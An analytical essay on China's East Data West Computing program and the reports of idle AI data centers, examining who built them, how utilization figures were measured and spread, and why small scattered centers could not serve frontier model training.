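# Underused Chinese Data Centers as Evidence of What the State Expects from AI

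## What did China build, and who decided to build it?

East Data West Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese government program that steers new data centers toward eight national hubs, several of them in the energy-rich interior. It began in February 2022 and soon became part of a much wider boom, in which provinces, counties, state telecom companies and private investors built facilities for AI. In 2024 and 2025, Chinese and foreign reporters found that much of the new capacity was idle. This could mean that local officials and investors had speculated and lost, that planners wanted spare room for later, or that the Chinese state doubted that the most advanced AI would bring early returns. Which explanation is right depends partly on what the data centers were for and who chose to build them.

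### Data centers and the work they do

A data center is a building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and network lines they need to run. Its size is often measured by the number of racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, but its computing capacity depends on its chips. For AI, the most important chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Chinese officials call a data center with accelerators an intelligent computing center (智算中心).

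Chinese officials state computing power, or compute, in PFLOPS (a million billion operations a second) or EFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS). The same chip scores higher when it works with shorter, less exact numbers. Hanso (2025) explains in *More Than Meets the AI*, a study for a defense institute in Tallinn, that 16-bit arithmetic (FP16) is faster and suits AI tasks, while 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) is slower and more precise. Officials report figures in both, often without saying which, so two totals for the same machines can differ widely.

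The two main kinds of AI work are training, which produces a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, compares their computing needs in its report on AI computing infrastructure, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). Training a general-purpose model with hundreds of billions of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) takes a cluster of ten thousand or more accelerators working as one machine. OpenAI used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about 100 days to train GPT-4, and Meta used about 16,000 newer H100s for 54 days to train Llama 3. CAICT considers a center of around 100 PFLOPS enough for inference or for adapting a smaller model to one industry.

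According to CAICT, most Chinese intelligent computing centers concentrate on adapting models for particular industries. So a large part of what China built was never suited to training frontier models, those at or near the best in the world.

### A program older than the AI boom

Stokols (2025), in *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan*, traces East Data West Computing to the development strategy of Guizhou, a poor province in the mountainous southwest. Li Zhanshu, then a provincial leader and later Xi Jinping's chief of staff, proposed a development zone there called Gui'an New Area in 2011. The province's cool weather, hydropower and tax breaks attracted Tencent, Huawei, Apple and the three state telecom carriers, and in 2016 Inner Mongolia set out to copy Guizhou's approach.

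In May 2021 four central agencies made the idea national policy: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the state planner; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission; and the National Energy Administration. Their implementation plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, justified the hubs by the spread of 5G and the explosive growth of data. It assigned the western hubs work that can tolerate a delay, namely background processing, offline analysis and storage backup. China Telecom had settled on much the same division of labor a year earlier. *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022), from its cloud arm, Tianyi Cloud, says the company's 2020 layout put backup and offline analysis in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou and kept time-sensitive services near the big cities.

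ChatGPT appeared eighteen months after the plan, so the four agencies are very unlikely to have sized their hubs for large language models. The original design is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing expects from advanced AI, but better evidence of a general belief in the value of computing power. Stokols told the news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026), that Chinese policy documents linked computing power to national power even before ChatGPT. The agencies were also aware of the danger of building too much, and the plan's basic principles include an instruction to avoid a headlong rush and a mismatch of supply and demand.

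The NDRC announced four of the hubs in December 2021 (Smolaks 2022, *China's Economic Planners Launch Four More National Data Center Clusters*) and the rest in February 2022. The official announcement on Gov.cn, the central government's website, grouped the program with the canals that carry water north and the pipelines and power lines that carry energy east. Sun Wei, an NDRC official, explained that the eastern regions, where most data centers stood, were running short of land and energy, while the west had plenty of both, especially renewable power.

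This reasoning suits storage better than AI. The NDRC argued that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene and Nick object that operating costs are a small part of the total cost of an AI facility. They cite a colleague's estimate that electricity is only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility. Chips and construction account for most of the rest, so a province with cheap power but no chips has little to offer a company that trains models.

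Western data centers can also use power from the region's wind and solar farms, which often produce more than the grid can use, as Simeng Deng of the consultancy Rystad Energy told AFP. The government wants data centers to draw 80 percent of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade. A planner could favor western data centers for these reasons, or to bring industry to poor provinces, without holding any particular view about AI.

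AI figures more directly in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which MIIT and five other central bodies issued in October 2023. The agencies wanted national computing capacity to pass 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35 percent of it for AI, and they named the western hubs among the places to concentrate intelligent computing centers. The news site Huanqiu put national capacity at 130 EFLOPS around the program's launch and expected demand to grow by more than 20 percent a year. Getting from 130 to 300 EFLOPS by the end of 2025 would take growth of roughly 24 percent a year, so by that measure the planners were extending a trend they already knew.

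### Where the capacity went

The eight hubs contain ten clusters, which are the districts set aside for data centers. The list below follows Hanso's map in *Mapping China's inland data centers*, with locations mostly from the newsletter Sinocities.

| Hub | Clusters | Location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Just northwest of Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta; Wuhu | Shanghai's outskirts; Anhui province |
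| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | In western China's two biggest cities |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Southwestern interior |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | South of the regional capital, Hohhot |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Loess plateau, northwest of Xi'an |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Northwestern interior |

Only the last four hubs are remote. Some accounts, including *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West* (Jin, 2022), list five western hubs, but the fifth is Chengdu-Chongqing, a region with two of the country's largest cities. The planned move inland is therefore smaller than the program's name suggests.

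Irene and Nick make the same point with CAICT's 2025 ranking of provinces, whose top ten are, in order, Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Hebei surrounds Beijing, and its leading cluster is just across the border from the capital. Guangdong and Jiangsu are rich coastal provinces with cheaper land on the edges of their big cities. Much of the building went to these three provinces, on sites close to customers and engineers, roughly where data centers are built in other countries too.

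Still, "fake" is too strong, because the westward move succeeded in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which had started years before the program existed. Both are in the top five of the CAICT list, and Guizhou has since overtaken Jiangsu, which ranks above it there. Guizhou's compute passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly triple the figure for 2024, and more than 90 percent of it was for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026). Jiangsu had 88 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Gansu and Ningxia, which started late, are not in the top ten, and Stokols doubted in 2025 that they could attract much investment beyond that of the state carriers.

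### How much China built

Counts of Chinese data centers run from about 150 to at least 7,000, mainly because people count different things. The largest number comes from Chen Yili, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, who told a Beijing conference in June 2025 that MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers, according to a Reuters story in the Malay Mail. Most of these cannot be large AI facilities, because China had only 60 intelligent computing centers in 2023, according to CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), an annual survey of computing power.

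The main boom followed from late 2023 to early 2024, when developers announced more than 500 new data center projects, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. By late 2024, nearly 150 intelligent computing center projects were running and nearly 400 more were under construction or still in planning, according to figures from the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* that Irene and Nick quote. So well over half of these projects were unfinished even at the height of the alarm about empty AI centers. Reuters found more than 100 cancellations of such projects in the eighteen months to July 2025.

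Estimates from analysts who map actual buildings fall somewhere in between. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) identified more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells this data, but their criticism of other estimates is fair, because published figures for Chinese capacity differ by a factor of fifteen.

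Official totals for compute are also hard to compare over time. China had 1,590 EFLOPS of AI compute and more than 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, which has coordinated the program since 2023. Its figures appear in *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a summary from CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council. Six months earlier, CAICT had counted 788 EFLOPS of AI compute, at FP16, and 10.85 million racks. By these figures, compute doubled in half a year while racks grew by about a quarter. New accelerators are more powerful than old ones, and operators may have filled empty racks, but a change in what officials count could also explain some of the jump.

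Local totals require even more caution. The figures Hanso collected for seven of the eight hubs at the end of 2024 add up to about 278 EFLOPS, but a few months later the National Data Administration reported 215.5 EFLOPS for all eight. Mixing figures for different numerical precisions probably explains part of the gap, and provinces may also have inflated their totals. All of these totals count installed equipment, whether or not it is in use.

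Spending figures show the timing more clearly. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents for computing centers and found that state investment rose from a little over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) in 2024. Another 12.4 billion yuan followed by July 2025, most of it in Xinjiang, a far-western region that is not one of the eight hubs. The tenfold rise in one year means that public bodies reacted quickly to the AI boom, but they spent little in absolute terms. By SemiAnalysis's count, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. That figure is from two years later and covers more than data centers, but the gap is too wide for the difference in dates to explain.

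### Planners, builders, landlords and tenants

Central planners chose the hubs and set the national targets, but they paid for only a small part of the construction. By mid-2024, total investment in the hubs had reached more than 200 billion yuan. About 44 billion of that was direct investment, which Stokols describes as government money. In several hubs, including Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, provincial officials lead the groups in charge of construction.

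Local governments and the companies they own had their own reasons to build and subsidies to offer, and their ambitions could go far beyond any national plan. Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, but its Zhongwei cluster aims for 800 by 2027, a goal that Hanso thinks unfeasible. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state body that runs settlements and businesses in the region, was responsible for 37 data centers in 2025 and was building ten more. *Backlash vs boom*, by Frank Chen of the South China Morning Post (2026), describes two projects in smaller places, a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a town in Dongguan, and a 5-billion-yuan center in the little-known county of Jiashan. The first phase of the Jiashan center has a capacity of 15,000 PFLOPS.

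The three state carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, held most of the data center market in the 2010s and still own a third of national capacity, according to SemiAnalysis. They built some of the facilities that could support serious training, including China Mobile's clusters of more than ten thousand accelerators in Hohhot and Harbin. CAICT puts the Harbin site at 6.93 EFLOPS. It says China Telecom builds "moderately ahead" of demand (适度超前), which is both a business strategy and an official policy phrase.

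Private landlords such as GDS, VNET and Chindata build data centers and lease them to technology companies. They depend on a few customers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies roughly a fifth of all delivered capacity in China and rents nearly all of what it uses. Sinocities reports that Chindata earns most of its revenue from ByteDance. Alibaba rents too, but it also builds its own data centers. It opened a large one near Zhangjiakou in 2016, five years before the national plan, and offers AI clusters that can grow to 100,000 accelerators. These tenants decide which buildings fill up. If ByteDance and Alibaba go elsewhere, a county that has built a data center and bought servers will struggle to find other tenants with comparable needs.

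Almost everyone on this list except the private companies belongs to the Chinese state in some sense, but some of their decisions are much better evidence than others of what the state expects from AI. The central government's targets, approvals and spending come closest to a national judgment. The carriers' decisions are weaker evidence. The carriers answer to the agency that supervises centrally owned companies, which was one of the six bodies behind the 2023 action plan, but they also sell computing services commercially, so a new center may just be ordinary business. A county investment company is a public body, but it has a local budget and is expected to deliver local growth, and it has no particular reason to have formed a view about the future of AI. ByteDance is a private company, so its leases are evidence about the market rather than the state's expectations.

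Once the glut became embarrassing, the central government also treated local governments and the three carriers differently. In 2025 the NDRC tightened its scrutiny of new data center projects and banned local governments from taking part in small ones, while MIIT asked the carriers to help build a network to sell the surplus computing capacity.

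## How much of the capacity was idle, and what do the figures measure?

Two well-known estimates are that up to 80 percent of China's new computing capacity was unused and that its data centers were running at 20 to 30 percent. Neither comes from a published survey, and they may not measure the same thing, even though they seem to agree. The first probably began as a report about unrented GPUs at some centers. Reuters got the second from four unnamed people and did not define it.

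### Racked, rented and working

Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of a Shanghai network company, told an industry conference in November 2026 that the sector should track three rates, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. The rack-up rate is the share of a data center's rack space that holds installed equipment. The allocation rate is the share of that equipment that customers have rented or reserved. Effective utilization is the share of installed computing capacity doing productive work. Zheng considers effective utilization the ultimate measure, because a customer can hold a GPU without steadily running anything useful on it.

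The rates can be far apart at a single site. Suppose a center has room for 1,000 accelerators:

| Measure | In this example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rack-up rate | The owner has installed 600 | 60 percent |
| Allocation rate | Customers rent 300 of the 600 | 50 percent |
| Effective utilization | On average, 180 of the 600 are working | 30 percent |
| Share of design capacity at work | 180 of a possible 1,000 | 18 percent |

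A reporter could accurately describe this center as 60 percent full, half rented or 82 percent idle.

Pricing also affects the gap between how much capacity is rented and how much is in use. CAICT surveyed prices and found that operators usually charge by the server-month for training large models from scratch, and by the accelerator-hour for adapting or running models. A customer who rents by the month also pays for the time between experiments, so a server can be rented but idle.

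Even a busy accelerator falls well short of its rated speed, partly because it waits for data from memory and from other chips. Engineers track this with model FLOPS utilization (MFU), which divides the calculations used to train a model by the number the hardware could perform in the same time. CAICT found that an MFU of 40 to 50 percent counts as good in practice, and that some operators have exceeded 50 percent under special conditions. A center that trained models on every accelerator around the clock would therefore still reach only 40 to 50 percent of its rated capacity. An industry claim that a center runs at 25 percent could mean that most of its machines have no customer, or that they are all rented but running badly tuned software.

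None of these measures covers chips that were never installed in a rack. In January 2025, Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* described a market in which many graphics cards, such as Nvidia's A100, which had once sold for nearly 100,000 yuan, were still in unopened boxes. An outsider cannot tell from a low rack-up rate whether the owner never bought the missing equipment or bought it and left it in storage.

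### Where the 80 percent came from

Complaints about idle AI centers started before China had finished most of them. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cites a late 2023 report by the Chinese outlet AI Technology Review that developers had overestimated demand, leaving servers idle and forcing some intelligent computing centers to close. The outlet estimated that a center with 1,250 servers could cost up to 1 billion yuan a year to run, mostly for power and depreciation.

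In April 2024, Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, a research body under the NDRC, said that building too much too early might create a glut. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) reported that by October, Helen Fang, head of industrial research at the bank HSBC, was saying that some data centers built by government-backed companies sat idle. Fang added that the idle centers tended to be outside the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand. Her description is more useful than many of the later percentages because it identifies the kind of center that had trouble.

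The 80 percent figure appeared in December 2024, when the Chinese business news site 36Kr reported that some centers could not rent out 80 percent of their GPUs, which means an allocation rate of 20 percent at an unknown number of sites. An article by Caiwei Chen in MIT Technology Review (2025) brought the problem to a much larger foreign audience on March 26, 2025. It drew on interviews with contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company, and described many newly built facilities as empty. The interviews are original evidence that the problem was real, but the percentage was secondhand. AIwire's summary of the article, *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), attributes to Chinese news outlets the claim that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused, and 36Kr was probably one of those outlets.

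The claim had already grown from some centers to all new capacity. Wccftech's *Has the AI data center bubble popped in China* widens it again, stating that more than 80 percent of all China's AI computing resources are idle. If "idle" means unrented, this is very hard to believe, because ByteDance's estimated fifth of delivered capacity would leave nothing for Alibaba, Tencent, the state carriers and everyone else. The ByteDance estimate is from a year later and covers data centers of every kind, but Wccftech's figure would still require an implausibly large change in one year.

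The rush to build AI centers began only after ChatGPT's debut in late 2022, so many of the centers running at the end of 2024 must have been quite new. A new center may have few customers because they need time to move their work there, and Zheng wants the industry to count the days between signing a contract and running the first stable production job. Some of the idle capacity at the end of 2024 was therefore probably temporary, but not all of it can have been, because AI Technology Review had found idle servers a year earlier.

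### Reuters' four sources

The other well-known estimate comes from a July 2025 Reuters story, carried by the Malay Mail, in which four unnamed people put utilization at around 20 to 30 percent. The story was mainly about local government-backed centers, but Reuters did not say whether the estimate covered only those, or whether the sources were counting machines that were rented or machines that were running.

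Reuters' figure of 20 percent utilization matches the earlier reports that 80 percent of capacity was unused, but it may not be independent confirmation of them. The 80 percent figure had already been in the Chinese press for seven months and in the foreign press for four. Reuters' sources may have had their own data, or they may have repeated what others in the industry were already saying.

The NDRC's actions better support the general claim. It began a nationwide assessment of data centers early in 2025. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the NDRC meant to screen out projects that lacked an agreement to buy their computing power or fell below a minimum utilization ratio. These two tests correspond roughly to allocation and effective utilization. The NDRC would have had little reason to introduce them unless it believed many centers were being built without customers. The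 person did not give the thresholds, so it is unclear what level of use the NDRC considered too low.

The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* gives utilization "as low as 20 to 30 percent" for some western data centers and compares it with an official goal of more than 60 percent. Those numbers probably come from Reuters. If so, the article presents an estimate of the usual rate as the bottom of a range and applies it only to the west. The comparison is also unsound because the official goal is for rack space, and a center could meet it while most of its installed machines sat idle.

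### An example from the west

The most detailed public case comes from *Science and Technology Daily*, in an article that Irene and Nick relay. It concerns an intelligent computing center more than 20 kilometers outside an unnamed western city, on a site chosen for its cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. The article also counts projects as of late 2024, so its figures are probably from around then. Less than 50 percent of the center's rack space was in use, and the actual utilization of the installed servers was below 30 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of the planned center that was working:

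0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15

So less than 15 percent of the design capacity was in use, assuming that the missing servers would have resembled the installed ones. Running the center cost more than 30 million yuan a year, which the owner had to recover from the part in use. That is far below AI Technology Review's estimate of up to 1 billion yuan, so the center was probably much smaller than the one in that estimate, or the newspaper left out depreciation.

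The 15 percent figure overstates how much money was wasted, because an owner who leaves a rack empty has not paid for the expensive chips that would have filled it. Somewhat more than 70 percent of the capacity of the servers this owner bought was idle, compared with more than 85 percent of the capacity in the original design. An investor would care more about the 70 percent, while a planner who had counted on the full capacity would care about the 85 percent.

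One center cannot represent the whole country, especially one that a newspaper chose as an example of what it calls "blind construction." But its low rack-up rate was not unusual for the region. China Electronics News (2022), a trade newspaper, reported in April 2022 that western data centers had filled less than half of their rack space, even after six or seven years of building. It added that the low rate kept these centers from fully using their energy advantage.

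That was seven months before ChatGPT appeared. The problem of half-empty buildings in the west therefore began with ordinary data centers, and it is weak evidence of what anyone expected from advanced AI. Accelerators that owners bought after 2022 and could not rent out are more relevant, but many reports on idle data centers do not separate them from the half-empty buildings.

### Two percentages that measure something else

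Some of the lowest published rates are for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run websites, databases and office software, rather than for AI chips. The State Information Center found that privately held servers used less than 5 percent of their CPU capacity, according to Che. "Privately held" probably means private cloud, in which an organization keeps servers for its own use, so the figure could include a ministry's servers as well as a company's. Deloitte (2024), in a report written with Alibaba, gives the same ceiling of 5 percent for private cloud and about 40 percent for public cloud, in which a provider shares its machines among many customers. Alibaba sells public cloud services, so it benefits from the contrast.

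CAICT's "cloud utilization rate" of about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States, is also misleading. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites it in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan. Because 28 percent falls within Reuters' range of 20 to 30 percent, a reader could easily mistake it for official confirmation that Chinese machines are mostly idle.

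The 28 percent figure almost certainly measures how widely organizations have adopted the cloud. Schaefer explains the gap with the United States by noting that Chinese state-owned companies and government agencies tend to keep computers on their own premises, which would affect where work runs rather than how busy the machines are. Deloitte gives a nearly identical pair of numbers, 28 percent for China and 65 percent for the United States, and describes them as public cloud's share of each country's computing power. The 28 percent is only indirectly related to idleness, because organizations with their own servers tend to leave more of that capacity unused.

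### What counts as normal

Low rates are largely normal for ordinary servers everywhere, so they mean less as evidence about China. *Data centers are eating the economy* (Saydag, 2025) puts average server use at 12 to 18 percent of capacity and says that even active servers rarely exceed 50 percent. Saydag gives no source and runs a company that sells access to underused machines, so the exact numbers deserve some suspicion, but they fit with the US government's experience. Deloitte says that some US government servers ran at 5 percent of capacity before a long consolidation program and at more than 65 percent afterward. The program closed about half of the government's data centers. The Chinese figure for in-house servers, less than 5 percent, is close to the rate for those US servers before consolidation.

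Deloitte also tries to compare the two countries as a whole. It starts with their shares of the world's computing power in 2023, 43 percent for the United States and 26 percent for China, and reduces them to 9.54 and 5.12 percent to account for low use. This implies that about 22 percent of American capacity and 20 percent of Chinese capacity was in use. Weighting Deloitte's own usage rates for public and private cloud instead gives about 28 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. By either method, most of the capacity in both countries was idle at any given moment.

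A utilization rate of 20 percent is ordinary for a company's own servers but terrible for a business that rents out accelerators. Companies keep spare ordinary servers for peak hours and breakdowns, and the spares are fairly cheap. Nobody would willingly leave many accelerators idle, because a single Nvidia H100 sold for up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on China's black market at the height of demand, according to MIT Technology Review.

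It is hard to say how bad utilization was, because good public figures for whole fleets of accelerators outside China are scarce. The best available benchmark is the MFU range of 40 to 50 percent, but it describes training jobs that are already running and ignores machines waiting for work. If Reuters' sources were comparing output with rated speed, their 20 to 30 percent was roughly half of what a good operator achieves on a training run. If they were counting the share of accelerators doing any work at all, utilization was far worse. So the evidence that China's AI centers had an unusual problem comes mainly from the reports of unrented GPUs, the cancellation of more than 100 projects and the NDRC's intervention, and only slightly from comparing utilization rates.

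### Which centers were idle

In November 2025, CAICT addressed the question of idle capacity more carefully than most of the press had. It found that the load on AI computing facilities varied widely, and that centers led by local governments or state-owned investment companies in particular had yet to deliver their full value. It also described a tendency to focus on construction and neglect operations, though it said this was changing. CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes these centers, so its criticism carries some weight. But it worded the finding gently and gave no national utilization rate.

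CAICT did give rates for two of its success stories. An AI supercomputing center in Ningbo, a rich port city south of Shanghai, has used more than 80 percent of its capacity since it opened in January 2023, serving over 40 organizations. In Lichuan, a county-level center made the DeepSeek models available in February 2025 alongside an older Chinese model, and its "fill rate" (填充率) passed 80 percent within three months of launch. CAICT does not define the fill rate, which may be closer to the share of capacity allocated than to the share effectively used. It also picked centers that were doing well. Even so, Lichuan is the sort of small inland place where one would expect an empty data center. Public backing and a remote site made idleness more likely, but a center with suitable software and local users could avoid it.

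The weak centers were also only part of the country's AI capacity, and perhaps a fairly small part. Internet companies accounted for 53 percent of the use of AI computing power and government for 9 percent, according to a market estimate that CAICT cites. The research firm IDC valued China's market for AI computing at $19 billion in 2024, and Reuters counted about $3.4 billion in government procurement that year, less than a fifth of IDC's figure. The two figures cover somewhat different things, and Reuters probably missed a good deal of buying by state-owned companies, so the true public share was likely higher. But even if every machine in those procurement documents had been idle, they would not have made up anything close to 80 percent of the country's AI capacity.

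There is strong evidence that by late 2024, many intelligent computing centers built by local governments, state-backed companies and inexperienced investors had few customers for their accelerators, especially small centers far from the big cities. At the worst centers, 80 percent of the GPUs had no renter. There is little evidence either way about the state carriers' large clusters. CAICT describes China Mobile's clusters in Hohhot and Harbin as running efficiently but does not say how busy they are. There are no comparable reports of mass idleness at ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent, which were buying accelerators in large numbers at the time.

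No public dataset shows effective utilization across the country, let alone breaks it down by owner, chip type and date. Officials prefer to publish installed capacity. Lian (2026), writing in the national statistics bureau's newspaper, reports that Hohhot has 125 EFLOPS of computing power, 96 percent of it for AI, and offers 50 million yuan a year in vouchers to help customers pay for computing, but gives no utilization rate. Some local trading platforms report sales. According to CAICT, one in Wuxi, near Shanghai, had connected 20 centers with a combined 3,555 PFLOPS, served 17 companies and sold about 24 million yuan of computing services. That is less than the western center's annual running costs, but the Wuxi centers can also sell directly to customers, so the platform's sales do not show how busy they are.

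The NDRC's nationwide assessment may have produced the missing figures, but the NDRC does not appear to have published them. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much of the capacity idle in late 2024 was put to use during 2025, or how much of it was ever suitable for the work that customers wanted.

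## Why did idle capacity and a shortage of chips exist together?

A company short of one kind of computing power often cannot use another kind instead. Nor can an AI developer combine a little computing power from each of a hundred data centers, though officials add it up across whole provinces as if it were electricity. Zheng, who proposed the three utilization rates, told the same conference that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global.

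Zheng blamed mismatches in chip type, time and place. Training needs large clusters of accelerators, while inference needs only small groups. Capacity is tight at busy hours and idle at others, and operators do not vary their prices to even out the load. Customers are in regions that lack power, not in those where it is cheap.

Timing alone can leave machines idle in a well-planned center. An operator who buys enough accelerators for the evening peak will have spare ones at four in the morning. CAICT describes centers that shift capacity between training and inference as demand changes, which works for jobs small enough to pause. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so it would be very hard to do in the gaps between other customers' busy hours.

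### What each kind of work needs

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. A frontier model is too big for one AI chip, so engineers divide the model and the text among thousands of chips. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes how these chips run in lockstep and exchange results at every step, at hundreds of gigabytes a second within a server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. If any link or chip is slow, all the other chips wait. Large-scale training therefore normally depends on fast links with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware owned by one operator.

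This is why CAICT sets a threshold of ten thousand high-end accelerators for pretraining, but only 100 PFLOPS for inference or fine-tuning (adapting a finished model to a particular task). *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, lists the rated speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B as 376 trillion operations a second at FP16. About 270 of these chips would reach the lower threshold.

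CAICT also estimates that pretraining consumes 90 to 99 percent of the computing that goes into training a large model, even though fine-tuning accounts for 90 percent of training uses. So most customers want a little compute, while a few want a huge amount in one place. Of the 144 companies that registered to develop large language models in 2024, only about 10 percent, or roughly 14, were still investing in large-scale training by 2025, according to Sixth Tone.

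Leasing GPUs to businesses for training was a core strategy for the latest generation of Chinese data centers, according to TechSpot. A center with a few hundred or a thousand accelerators was too small to serve the 14 companies and had many competitors for other customers.

### A hundred centers with spare chips

Suppose that a hundred centers have 1,000 accelerators each, and that 70 percent of the accelerators at every center are idle:

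100 × 1,000 × 0.70 = 70,000

The 70,000 idle accelerators are spread across data centers that are each too small to host the 10,000-accelerator cluster that CAICT recommends for pretraining. Together they would make seven such clusters, and they are nearly three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. But no center can offer more than 700, so a developer who wanted 10,000 would have to combine the spare chips of at least 15 centers. Even a center that dropped all its other customers could provide only 1,000.

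For smaller jobs, 700 accelerators are plenty. If they were Ascend 910Bs, their combined rated speed would be about 263 PFLOPS, more than twice what CAICT considers enough for fine-tuning or inference. All hundred centers could do such work at the same time if they had the customers. A hospital or carmaker could therefore use the surplus in this example to adapt an existing model, but it would be almost useless to a company that wants to train a new frontier model.

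Real centers vary in size much more than these, and a few of the largest could have housed a serious training run on their own. The example fits the small centers that local governments and investors built, which are also most often described as idle.

### Could developers have joined several sites together?

Google has already trained its Gemini model across several data centers, according to *Multicluster training*, a set of technical notes by Lockwood. Engineers arranged Google's own AI chips in groups of 4,096, gave each group a complete copy of the model, and combined the groups' results over the network. Nvidia has also run large-scale training of a 340-billion-parameter model across more than one data center.

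Chinese carriers have also tried training models across separate clusters. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometers with more than 95 percent of the performance of a single cluster, and that China Mobile achieved more than 98 percent in a trial with a 70-billion-parameter model. CAICT does not say how many accelerators each trial used, and it presents both as technical breakthroughs rather than routine service.

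Newer methods reduce the need for fast links by letting each site work alone for longer before it exchanges results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives figures for a model with 5 billion parameters trained across two data centers, where each training step takes one second of computing. Keeping the chips busy 95 percent of the time would take a link of 198 gigabits a second with the ordinary method, 3.3 with the new one, and less than 1 if the data is also compressed. The model is small by frontier standards, and a larger one would have more data to exchange.

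Trials that combine separately owned machines are even further from the scale of frontier models. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a model with 0.6 billion parameters across three public supercomputers, LUMI, Frontier and Snellius. The system had to handle machines joining late or dropping out on schedule.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart could jointly pretrain a very large model. Its design places new data centers at 23 gas power plants and links them with a purpose-built fiber network 4,800 kilometers long. A companion article, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, finds that training over the ordinary internet is also technically feasible at frontier scale, but that developers using this approach are unlikely to gather enough compute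 this decade.

This evidence greatly weakens the claim that frontier training has to happen at one site, but it gives much less reason to think the scattered Chinese centers could have been used for it. Google had thousands of identical chips in each group and controlled all of them, whereas a developer in the example would need agreements with 15 owners, who might have different chips and network equipment. Most of the relevant research is also from 2025 and 2026, too late to help anyone fill an empty center in 2024.

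Scattered chips can be more useful after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and engineers adjust it according to how well it does. Producing the attempts is a form of inference, so it can happen in a different data center from the training. *TensorHub* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs in one data center while 8 GPUs in another produced the attempts. Each training step took 60 seconds, 13 percent faster than with an existing method of moving data between the sites. This was also a small test, but a frontier developer could use spare inference chips in another city in the same way.

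### Incompatible chips, old servers and missing skills

Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software and Huawei's Ascend chips with a system called CANN. A program written for one has to be converted before it will run on the other. Blablová and Rahman note that CANN appeared twelve years after CUDA, and that developers often complain of its bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to help Baidu, Tencent and other big customers convert their programs, but a county data center would be unlikely to get the same help.

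These differences led large companies to divide their work by chip. ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for inference, so an idle Ascend center was a poor substitute for the Nvidia cluster they were short of. But Huawei's chips can train large models. CAICT says China Telecom trained a model with a trillion parameters using a pool of about ten thousand Chinese-made accelerators in Shanghai. The carrier had the chips in one place and could afford to develop its own software for them.

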